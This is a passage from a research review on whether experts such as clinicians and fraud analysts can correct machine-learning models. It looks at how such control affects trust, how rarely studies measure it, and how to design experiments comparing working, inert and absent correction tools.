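The first experiment used the same photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked each photograph right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their answers and others that it wouldn't. Being told that the system would learn made no detectable difference, but the people told this were only moderately convinced. They gave an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

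Correcting the boxes made people think the system had got worse over time, but it didn't significantly lower their trust or their estimates of accuracy. The effect on accuracy estimates was close to significant, with a reported *p*-value of 0.050. The paper's abstract reports that both fell, which was true in the 2020 study but not in this experiment. This experiment also isn't an independent replication, because two of its four groups were people from the 2020 study.

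The other two experiments used textbook passages. A simple program classified each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its choice. One group reviewed the results without expecting the system to change. A second corrected the topic and rated the words, believing that the system would learn from this. A third also chose its own five words and put them in order. The last experiment varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had influenced the results.

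| | Photographs | Passages, fixed order | Passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 university students |
| Effect of fuller feedback on trust | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of fuller feedback on estimated accuracy | None detected (*p* = 0.050) | None detected (*p* = 0.39) | None detected (*p* = 0.42) |
| Estimated accuracy over the three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

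Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so a correction repairs an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best reveal a topic is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly, and that only the passages came with anything like an explanation. Trust didn't fall significantly in the photograph experiment, so the contrast depends mostly on the 2020 study. The clearest difference is that estimates of accuracy fell with the photographs and rose with the passages. But this happened across all groups, including people who gave no feedback on the passages, so feedback can't be its main cause.

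### Explanations without a way to respond

Another pair of experiments found that feedback could raise trust in a task with one right answer. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked 180 online workers in each experiment to imagine sorting their boss's emails with a model that labelled them "hockey" or "baseball". Participants reviewed 20 emails, and half saw the three words that had influenced the model most. Some participants could not give feedback, others confirmed or corrected each label, and others named three words that the model should use. The researchers said they would add this feedback to the model after the last email, so participants did not expect to see its effect sooner.

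The first experiment used a weak model with an accuracy of 76.5%. The table gives the share of participants who said they would be frustrated if they had to use it.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it, so people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated. The researchers had expected this group to resent seeing faults they couldn't fix, but participants' written comments suggested that a bigger cause was the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words exposed. Trust rose with feedback and fell with explanations.

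The second experiment used a model with an accuracy of 94.4%. Few people were frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback changed this significantly. However, people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither the task nor an explanation. Asking for detailed feedback can therefore reduce trust when a model makes few errors.

Many participants expected the model to learn even without feedback. Of those who gave the weak model no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong.

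After the first experiment, the researchers added each participant's feedback to the weak model to measure its effect. The labels participants corrected raised the model's accuracy to an average of 83.6%, and the words they named raised it to 86.2%. These gains were almost the same whether or not participants had seen explanations, even though explanations had changed how they felt about the model.

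### Three readings of the results

Honeycutt and colleagues proposed in 2020 that correcting errors makes them stand out more. Someone who redraws a box spends longer on the mistake and may remember it better than the many correct photographs. In their 2026 paper, they add that this happens mainly when the error is factual, whereas adjusting a subjective output brings it closer to the user's view.

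A third possibility is that people accept a decision more readily if they have had a say, even if their input changes little. Honeycutt and colleagues describe psychological studies from the 1990s in which people trusted a team leader more when the leader considered their input. Trust fell when the leader ignored their input, so the benefit may depend on people believing that their input is considered.

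| Result | Errors become salient | Output moves closer to the user's view | Having a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people used a forecast they could adjust slightly | Doesn't explain it | Fits poorly, since 2 percentiles were nearly as attractive as 10 | Fits |
| Correcting boxes lowered trust in 2020 | Fits | Fits, since the errors were factual | Conflicts |
| Believing that the system would learn made no difference | Fits | Makes no clear prediction | Conflicts, though the belief was weak |
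| Choosing words for passages had no detectable effect | Conflicts | Fits only in part, since trust didn't rise | Conflicts |
| Correcting email labels raised trust in the weak model | Conflicts | Conflicts, since each label was right or wrong | Fits |

The forecasting studies don't fit the distinction between fact and opinion well. Honeycutt and colleagues count them among the studies of subjective feedback, but each student had one true rank, and participants earned money for getting close to it. Unlike in the face-finding task, participants couldn't see whether the model was wrong when they adjusted its forecasts. Whether people can see the model's errors may therefore matter more than whether a right answer exists.

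The experiments also measured different things. The statements about the photographs mostly concerned how well the system was performing, whereas Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model with their boss's emails in future, after it had supposedly learned. Naming words for the weak model raised this kind of trust but lowered ratings of how well the model could tell the two sports apart. Correcting a tool could make it seem less accurate, while having the chance to correct it could make people more willing to use it. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the lower trust among people who named words for the strong model.

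### From online workers to clinicians and fraud analysts

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers, doing tasks that took less than half an hour and had no consequences for anyone else. The results are good evidence that people's feelings about control can differ from its effects, since one example is enough to show this. But we can't reliably infer from them the size, or even the direction, of the effect on a hospital ward or in a fraud department.

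Many errors in healthcare and fraud detection are harder to see than a missing box, because experts may learn the true outcome late or never. If making corrections reduces trust by drawing attention to errors, it could reduce trust less in these settings. But experts may also recognise errors that lay people would miss, which would reduce trust more.

Experts can have information that the model lacks, but participants in the forecasting studies had the same nine facts as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits on adjustment may not improve accuracy when the forecaster knows something important, and they call for research with professional forecasters. If a physician sees that a patient has become confused, a two-percentage-point limit on changes to the risk score would block the correction the hospital needs.

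Participants in the experiments also had to give feedback, whereas most experts choose when to correct a tool. Experts use a tool for months, which is long enough to notice if their corrections have no effect. An analyst who marks the same harmless payroll run as legitimate every month will eventually notice that the alerts keep coming. If the analyst was told that the system was learning, that claim could then reduce trust by more than it had raised it.

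The few studies with healthcare experts described earlier don't show a simple link between control and trust either. Trust hardly changed among the experts who edited the diabetes data, but pathologists trusted an image search more when they could refine it.

### More trust in a model that is wrong

A higher trust score is useful only if it leads people to rely on the model when it is right. In an invented example, a hospital adds a slider that has no effect on the model's outputs but makes physicians trust the tool more. The share of outputs they override falls from 50% to 30% when the model is wrong and from 5% to 2% when it is right. The table shows how many errors remain in 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

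| | Errors before the slider | Errors after the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong in 10% of cases | 50 missed + 45 introduced = 95 | 70 missed + 18 introduced = 88 |
| Model wrong in 30% of cases | 150 missed + 35 introduced = 185 | 210 missed + 14 introduced = 224 |

The trust questionnaire could give the same result in both rows, even though the extra trust prevents seven errors with the better model and causes 39 with the worse one. Too little trust can be just as harmful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators who distrusted automated alarms switched them off, and accidents increased.

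A hospital that knew its model was accurate could prevent seven errors by adding the useless slider. But physicians would be answering for decisions while believing they had control that they didn't, and their trust would stay high if the model later got worse. A real control with a narrow range avoids this deception. In the forecasting studies, such a control also persuaded most people to use the model, even though they knew exactly how little they could change.

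## How often controllability has been measured, and how to measure it

Most experiments on perceived control used students and online workers. Four teams have reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations, and their counts give a first idea of how often studies have measured control, with experts or anyone else. The counts are low, but the teams searched different literature and meant different things by control.

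### What the reviews counted

Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve conferences on AI and data science, held from 2014 to 2020, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They kept 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. Only two of these measured how far users could influence an explanation. That count covers the methods in the review's main text, which concentrates on evaluation without users. User-study methods are in a supplement, and Nauta and colleagues did not read the papers' own appendices, so we can't tell from the count how often user studies measured control. Only about one in five of the papers that introduced a method included a user study.

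Kim and colleagues searched five databases in November 2023 and kept 73 papers containing 77 user studies. None of the studies measured control over explanations. Some measured perceived control over the system, but at most 20 did, because it was not among the four most common of the 30 properties, and the fourth, task performance, appeared in 20 studies. By comparison, 46 studies measured trust.

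One of the two more recent reviews, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), examined 82 user studies, all of which used a real model. It counts a study as evaluating controllability if the study assessed whether users felt they had some control over the system, for example because they could undo an action, correct the system or zoom in on an explanation. Four studies did this, compared with about 30 that evaluated trust.

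*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies from two computing and engineering databases. The reviewers found one study that measured control. It was in a paper on LIMEADE, a method that lets users advise a model after seeing its explanations. Agency and perceived autonomy also appeared in one paper each. The review's classification omits all three concepts because it includes only those that occur in at least five papers.

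| Review | Works examined | Kind of control | Number that measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 361 papers on explanation methods | Users' influence on an explanation | 2, not counting methods in the supplement |
| Kim and colleagues | 77 user studies | Users' influence on an explanation | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues | The same 77 | Whether explanations make the system seem controllable | Some, at most 20 |
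| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare user studies | Perceived control over the system or explanation | 4 |
| Mangold and colleagues | 65 user studies | Control, as a named measure | 1 |

These numbers can't meaningfully be added up, because some research appears in several reviews. For example, work by Panigutti and colleagues on explanations for clinicians is in all three reviews of user studies.

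In four studies in the healthcare review, experts had more power over a model than most users in the review, but researchers appear not to have asked them whether they felt in control. In three of these studies, physical therapists could give feedback on the features that a system used to assess rehabilitation. In the other, health experts could remove parts of a model that they considered problematic. None of these is among the four studies that evaluated controllability. The review defines controllability as how much control users perceive, so the researchers may still have tested whether the experts' changes worked.

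### Studies that the reviews could miss

All four teams searched for work on explanations, so a study that tests a tool for correcting a model without explaining anything may not appear in any of their counts. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues discarded 39 healthcare papers for not evaluating an explanation. Kim and colleagues excluded systems that work with images and studies in which all participants used the same version of a tool, which is often how new interfaces are first tested.

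The search terms also favoured studies of other properties, so a study that measured only control would have been harder to find. Mangold and colleagues required every paper to contain "trust", "engagement" or "cognitive load". Kim and colleagues included "trust" and "understandable" in their search terms, and acknowledge that this may have skewed their sample towards studies of trust and understanding.

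Literature searches can miss relevant studies. The developers of SMILY, the pathologists' image search, measured control directly in a study published in 2019. Nauta and colleagues covered that period, but the study's title contains none of their search words, and their twelve conferences do not include the main ones on human-computer interaction. Kim and colleagues could not have included it because it uses images. The 2025 comparison of manual and automated steering by healthcare workers and the 2026 test of Attune appeared after all four searches.

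The missing studies are most likely in interactive machine learning, where researchers often measure how users' corrections affect a model, usually as a change in accuracy, without calling it controllability. Smith-Renner and colleagues did so when they retrained their email model on each participant's feedback. Counting such work would raise the totals, perhaps considerably.

It would probably add fewer studies with domain experts. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues found little input from non-technical experts in their survey of feedback methods, but they didn't classify the methods by whether anyone measured control, so their survey only indirectly supports the claim that such studies are rare. Lai and colleagues' survey of human-AI decisions doesn't provide direct evidence either, because it excludes studies meant to improve the model.

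Control has therefore been measured more often than the four reviews suggest, but it seems to have been measured only rarely with clinicians or fraud analysts. A firm count would require searching the interactive machine learning literature for studies with domain experts and recording whether each one measured the effect of corrections, perceived control or both.

### Fraud studies

None of the four teams reports a separate count for fraud detection. The most common fields in the sample of Kim and colleagues were healthcare, with 16 papers, and education, with nine, so every other field, including fraud detection, had at most nine. Mangold and colleagues included the experiment by Jesus and colleagues with three fraud analysts, which measured the speed and accuracy of decisions but not control.

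The later experiment with the same analysts also did not measure whether experts could change a model's later scores, and neither did the studies with fraud experts at Achmea, Rabobank and another European bank. The five studies involved about 15 people in total. There are other fraud studies, and some may have measured control.

Some of the missing evidence may exist inside companies. A bank that had tested how well its analysts can control a system would have reason not to publish the details, since criminals could learn from them. Fraud departments are still better placed than hospitals to study control. If their software logs every change to a rule or threshold, along with the decisions before and after it, they already have much of the data they would need.

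### A clinical checklist without an item on control

Researchers tend to report what journals and reviewers ask for, so checklists can influence what they measure. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose 14 items for evaluating and reporting explanations in clinical software. They based the list on earlier papers and on qualitative research in Australia, including interviews. They present it as provisional until a wider panel of experts can agree on a standard.

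None of the 14 items covers whether clinicians can override, correct or otherwise control the system. The item on actionability covers whether an explanation helps a clinician take a safe and appropriate action for the patient. For instance, a long hospital stay may signal a higher risk, but the clinician can do nothing about it, so an explanation that mentions it isn't very actionable.

Two other items mention changes to the model. For one, researchers compare the main features behind correct and incorrect outputs and report whether they used the findings to improve the model. For the other, they report whether they used findings on bias to improve it. Both items describe improvements that developers make, so a team could complete the whole checklist for a tool that no clinician can change.

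Brankovic and colleagues took coherence, confidence and consistency from the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues but left out controllability, which is also on that list. Yet they advise clinicians to treat explanations "only as an adjunct" to their own judgement, which assumes that clinicians are free to disagree with the tool.

A fifteenth item could cover what users can change, how long the change lasts, and how often it has the effect they intended. Developers of a tool with no such controls could say so in one sentence, so that hospitals would at least know this before buying it.

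### Why researchers seldom measure control

Part of the reason is that many prototypes give users nothing to control. Kim and colleagues included studies that used mock-ups, in which researchers write the outputs or explanations by hand. A mock-up can't learn from a correction, so researchers can use one to measure perceived control but not whether a correction works.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded mock-ups, though, so mock-ups can't explain the low count in healthcare. A real model can be just as unresponsive if researchers train it once and freeze it before the experiment. Only 18 of the 82 healthcare studies had interactive elements, and only two of those evaluated control. An interactive element may only let users filter a chart or point at a bar to see its value.

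Researchers also have little reason to measure how well users can adjust a system if they don't expect users to adjust it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sorted the studies by why users might want an explanation. They found 50 about supporting a decision, 24 about judging what the system could do, and none about what the review calls "adapting control", in which users learn how a system works so that they can adjust its behaviour.

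Experts are also hard to recruit. Among the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, the 26 with expert users averaged 24 participants, and the smallest had two. The 33 studies with lay people who would never use the tool averaged 165. This gives researchers who need many participants a strong incentive to study people who have no professional reason to correct the model.

Finally, researchers test most healthcare prototypes with users only once. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give this as one reason just two of their 82 studies evaluated reliance, which develops as people use a system repeatedly. One-time testing also makes control hard to measure. If a hospital retrains its model every six months, a physician in an hour-long session can't see what happened to a correction unless the researchers speed up or simulate the retraining.

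### What two groups of 12 can detect

An average expert study, with 24 participants, could compare two versions of a tool by giving each to 12 people. The smallest difference that such a study can reliably detect follows from a standard approximation. With *n* people in each group, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

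standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For *n* = 12, *d* is 2.80 × 0.408 = 1.14. If ratings of perceived control on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an invented figure), the tool would have to raise the average rating by almost 1.4 points.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Experts needed in each group | Chance of detecting it with 12 in each group |
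|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 12 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 8% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the approximation is less accurate for small groups. A study of 24 experts would usually miss a difference of half a standard deviation, even though a difference of that size could matter in practice. Haag's pooled estimate of the benefit of explanations was 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 1,940 people in each group.

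Small studies can also make a tool look better than it is when readers see only the statistically significant results. With 12 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.80 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.5, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 60%.

Larger expert studies are possible but unusual. The 2025 comparison of manual and automated steering included 74 healthcare workers recruited online, 37 in each group, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. In Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed this as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can find only a few experts interview them thoroughly instead of testing hypotheses.

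That is good advice for studies of perceived control. It applies less to the question of whether corrections work, because researchers can test that on many cases for each expert. Suppose 12 experts each make ten corrections with one tool, and 12 others do the same with another. Corrections by the same person resemble each other, so the 120 in each group carry less information than 120 from different people. If the correlation between one person's corrections is 0.1 (an invented figure), they count as

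$$\frac{120}{1 + 9 \times 0.1} \approx 63$$

independent ones. The study could then detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share of corrections that succeed. A working tool should easily beat a useless one by more than that.

### Measures that already exist

The two papers Nauta and colleagues found are by Dong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who surveyed expert feedback). Both measured how accurate written explanations were after users gave feedback, so the gain is the accuracy after feedback minus the accuracy before it. For example, if a program's explanations matched a reference text 50% of the time at first and 65% after three rounds of feedback (invented numbers), the gain would be 15 percentage points.

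This is easy to calculate, but it measures improvement towards a reference, which may not be what the user asked for. A physician might ask for a shorter explanation and get a more accurate one of the same length. The gain would be positive even though the tool ignored the request. The measure also does not show whether the score changed.

The concept-level satisfaction ratio, which one of the two papers also used, comes closer to the user's intention. One way to write it is

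$$\frac{\text{wanted concepts mentioned} + \text{unwanted concepts left out}}{\text{all concepts the user commented on}}$$

In an invented example, a physician wants explanations to mention breathing rate, blood pressure and troponin, but not the ward or the hour of admission. The next explanation mentions breathing rate, troponin and the ward. It includes two of the three wanted concepts and leaves out one of the two unwanted ones, so it meets three of the five requests, a ratio of 60%. Researchers should compare this with the ratio for the explanation given before the request, which might already have been 60%.

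Even a perfect ratio doesn't show that the model has stopped using the ward. Researchers can check by changing only the ward in the patient's record and seeing whether the score changes.

The blind ratings that SMILY's developers collected could work for many other tools, since they keep raters' hopes for a tool from influencing the result. For example, a physician could ask a language model to put more emphasis on medication changes in a discharge letter, and other physicians could rate both versions without knowing which is which.

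Measuring perceived control requires a questionnaire or an interview. Of the four healthcare studies that measured it, two used fixed-answer questions and two used open questions. Attune's users rated their control in general, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system had used people's feedback correctly. Researchers can check answers to the narrower question against what the system did.

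Researchers seldom reuse each other's questions, which makes results hard to compare. Kim and colleagues found that only 19 of 73 papers used an evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other paper. Four studies adopted the same scale for satisfaction with explanations, but none used it unchanged. Two kept eight of its nine items, one kept five, and the fourth didn't specify. Even trust, the most popular subject, lacks well-tested questions. Mangold and colleagues found that four of 28 trust questionnaires were at least partly validated, meaning that earlier research had checked whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

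A single question about "control" is also ambiguous. Under the healthcare review's definition, zooming in on a chart and correcting the system both count as control, so a nurse who can only zoom might reasonably answer 4 out of 5. It would be better to ask separately about control over the decision, the output, the explanation, the data and the model. An item about the model could read, "When I corrected the tool, it handled similar patients differently afterwards." Researchers can check the answer against the tool's records.

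### A study with a working tool, an inert tool and no tool

None of these measures covers everything in the working definition of controllability, but researchers could combine them in one experiment. The experts would use a copy of a model on past cases with known outcomes, so that no patient or customer could come to harm. Each expert would work with one of three versions:

- With the working tool, the expert makes a correction, and the software retrains the model on it.
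- With the inert tool, the screen and the waiting time are the same, and the software also retrains the model, but without the correction.
- With no correction tool, the expert can only override single outputs, which is also possible in the other two versions.

The inert version has to retrain as well because training usually involves some randomness, so a few outputs would change even if nobody corrected anything. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake accidental changes for successful corrections.

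Before each correction, the expert writes down which cases should change and in which direction. An analyst might write, "Orders from abroad should score lower if the account is more than five years old." Without this record, nobody can tell afterwards whether a change was intended. The researchers then use the description to pick target cases from a set that the expert has never seen. The correction should leave all other cases in that set unchanged.

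| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Intended change | The share of target cases whose output moves as the expert asked |
| Spillover | The share of other cases whose output changes |
| Damage | The number of other cases that change from right to wrong |
| Time | Minutes spent on the correction, plus the wait until its effect is visible |
| Persistence | Intended change on new cases after the next regular retraining |
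| Perceived control | Answers to the questionnaire, and the expert's guess about whether the tool used the correction |

Spillover includes any change outside the target cases, even if the new output is better, because the expert did not ask for it. Damage is the part of spillover that could hurt a patient or cost money. A complete account would also list the non-target cases that changed from wrong to right.

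In an invented example, the merchant's analysts make the correction about orders from abroad. The test set contains 40 legitimate orders that fit the description but that the model blocks, and 960 other orders. Each order is worth $100.

| | Working tool | Inert tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target orders that the model no longer blocks | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 26 |
| Other orders that become missed frauds | 12 of 960 | 5 of 960 | 7 |

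The working tool achieved the intended change in 75% of target cases, compared with 10% by accident, so the analysts clearly had control over these orders. But by the merchant's cost estimates, releasing 26 more legitimate orders would save $2,080 and missing seven more frauds would cost $2,100, for a net loss of $20. Researchers would have recommended the tool if they had reported only the intended change, and concluded that the correction achieved nothing if they had reported only the money. With both results, the developers would know to reduce the side effects.

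The comparison should include the time a correction takes, because experts could spend that time on cases. If the correction took an analyst five minutes (also an invented figure), the analyst could have reviewed about six transactions in that time, at 51 seconds each. A correction that fixes 26 wrongly blocked orders could easily be worth that time if it lasts.

Many corrections may not persist, because labels that arrive later can outweigh them, as in the card-fraud replay by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. In the example, suppose that after the next retraining the working tool releases only 12 of 40 new target orders, while the inert tool still releases four. The extra releases have then fallen from 26 to 8, so about 31% of the effect has survived. Researchers can measure this without bringing the experts back, by saving the corrections, replaying the following months of data and retraining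 on the usual schedule.

Measuring perceived control requires two comparisons. Comparing an inert tool, in which corrections have no effect, with no tool shows how much people's sense of control rises merely because they have something to press. Comparing a working tool with the inert one shows how much more it rises when corrections have an effect. If the first difference is large and the second is close to zero, a high rating of perceived control is not evidence that the tool works.

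Asking experts to guess whether the tool used their corrections is a stricter test. If 70% of experts with the working tool and 65% of those with the inert tool believe it did (invented figures), they can barely tell the two apart. Researchers should ask before revealing any results, then show the experts how the target cases changed and ask again. If the guesses become much more accurate, a real tool should include that display.

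The researchers also have to decide what to tell participants. Telling everyone that the tool learns would deceive the group using the inert version, which ignores corrections. Telling everyone that some versions use corrections and others don't would be more honest. This may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so ratings of perceived control might be lower in all groups, but the comparison between groups would still be fair. An inert tool should never run on live cases, because a physician might rely on a correction that the software had ignored.

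Three groups make the shortage of experts worse. With 24 people, each group would have eight, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of 1.40 standard deviations in perceived control. An alternative is for every expert to use all three versions, in random order and with different faults to correct each time. If each person's ratings of two versions have a correlation of 0.5 (an assumption), 24 experts are enough to detect a difference of

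$$2.80 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times (1 - 0.5)}{24}} \approx 0.57$$

standard deviations. The drawback is that an expert who has caught the inert tool ignoring a correction may distrust the next version as well. Researchers can check for this by looking separately at the first version each person used, although they would then be back to eight people per group. Five hospitals that followed the same plan with 24 experts each could detect a difference of 0.26.

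If researchers plant faults in the model, they know exactly what a good correction would achieve, but planted faults may be more obvious than real ones. A study could use one of each, such as a planted fault that makes the model read a feature in the wrong units and a real fault from the model's record of errors. Some cases should contain no fault, and experts should be free to decide that the model needs no correction, because a tool that encourages people to change a model that was right could do more harm than one that does nothing.

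A team without the resources for all this could still learn a lot from its next user study by asking each expert what they want to change before they change it, saving the outputs from before and after, and repeating the retraining once without the corrections. This adds perhaps a minute to each correction and requires no extra participants.
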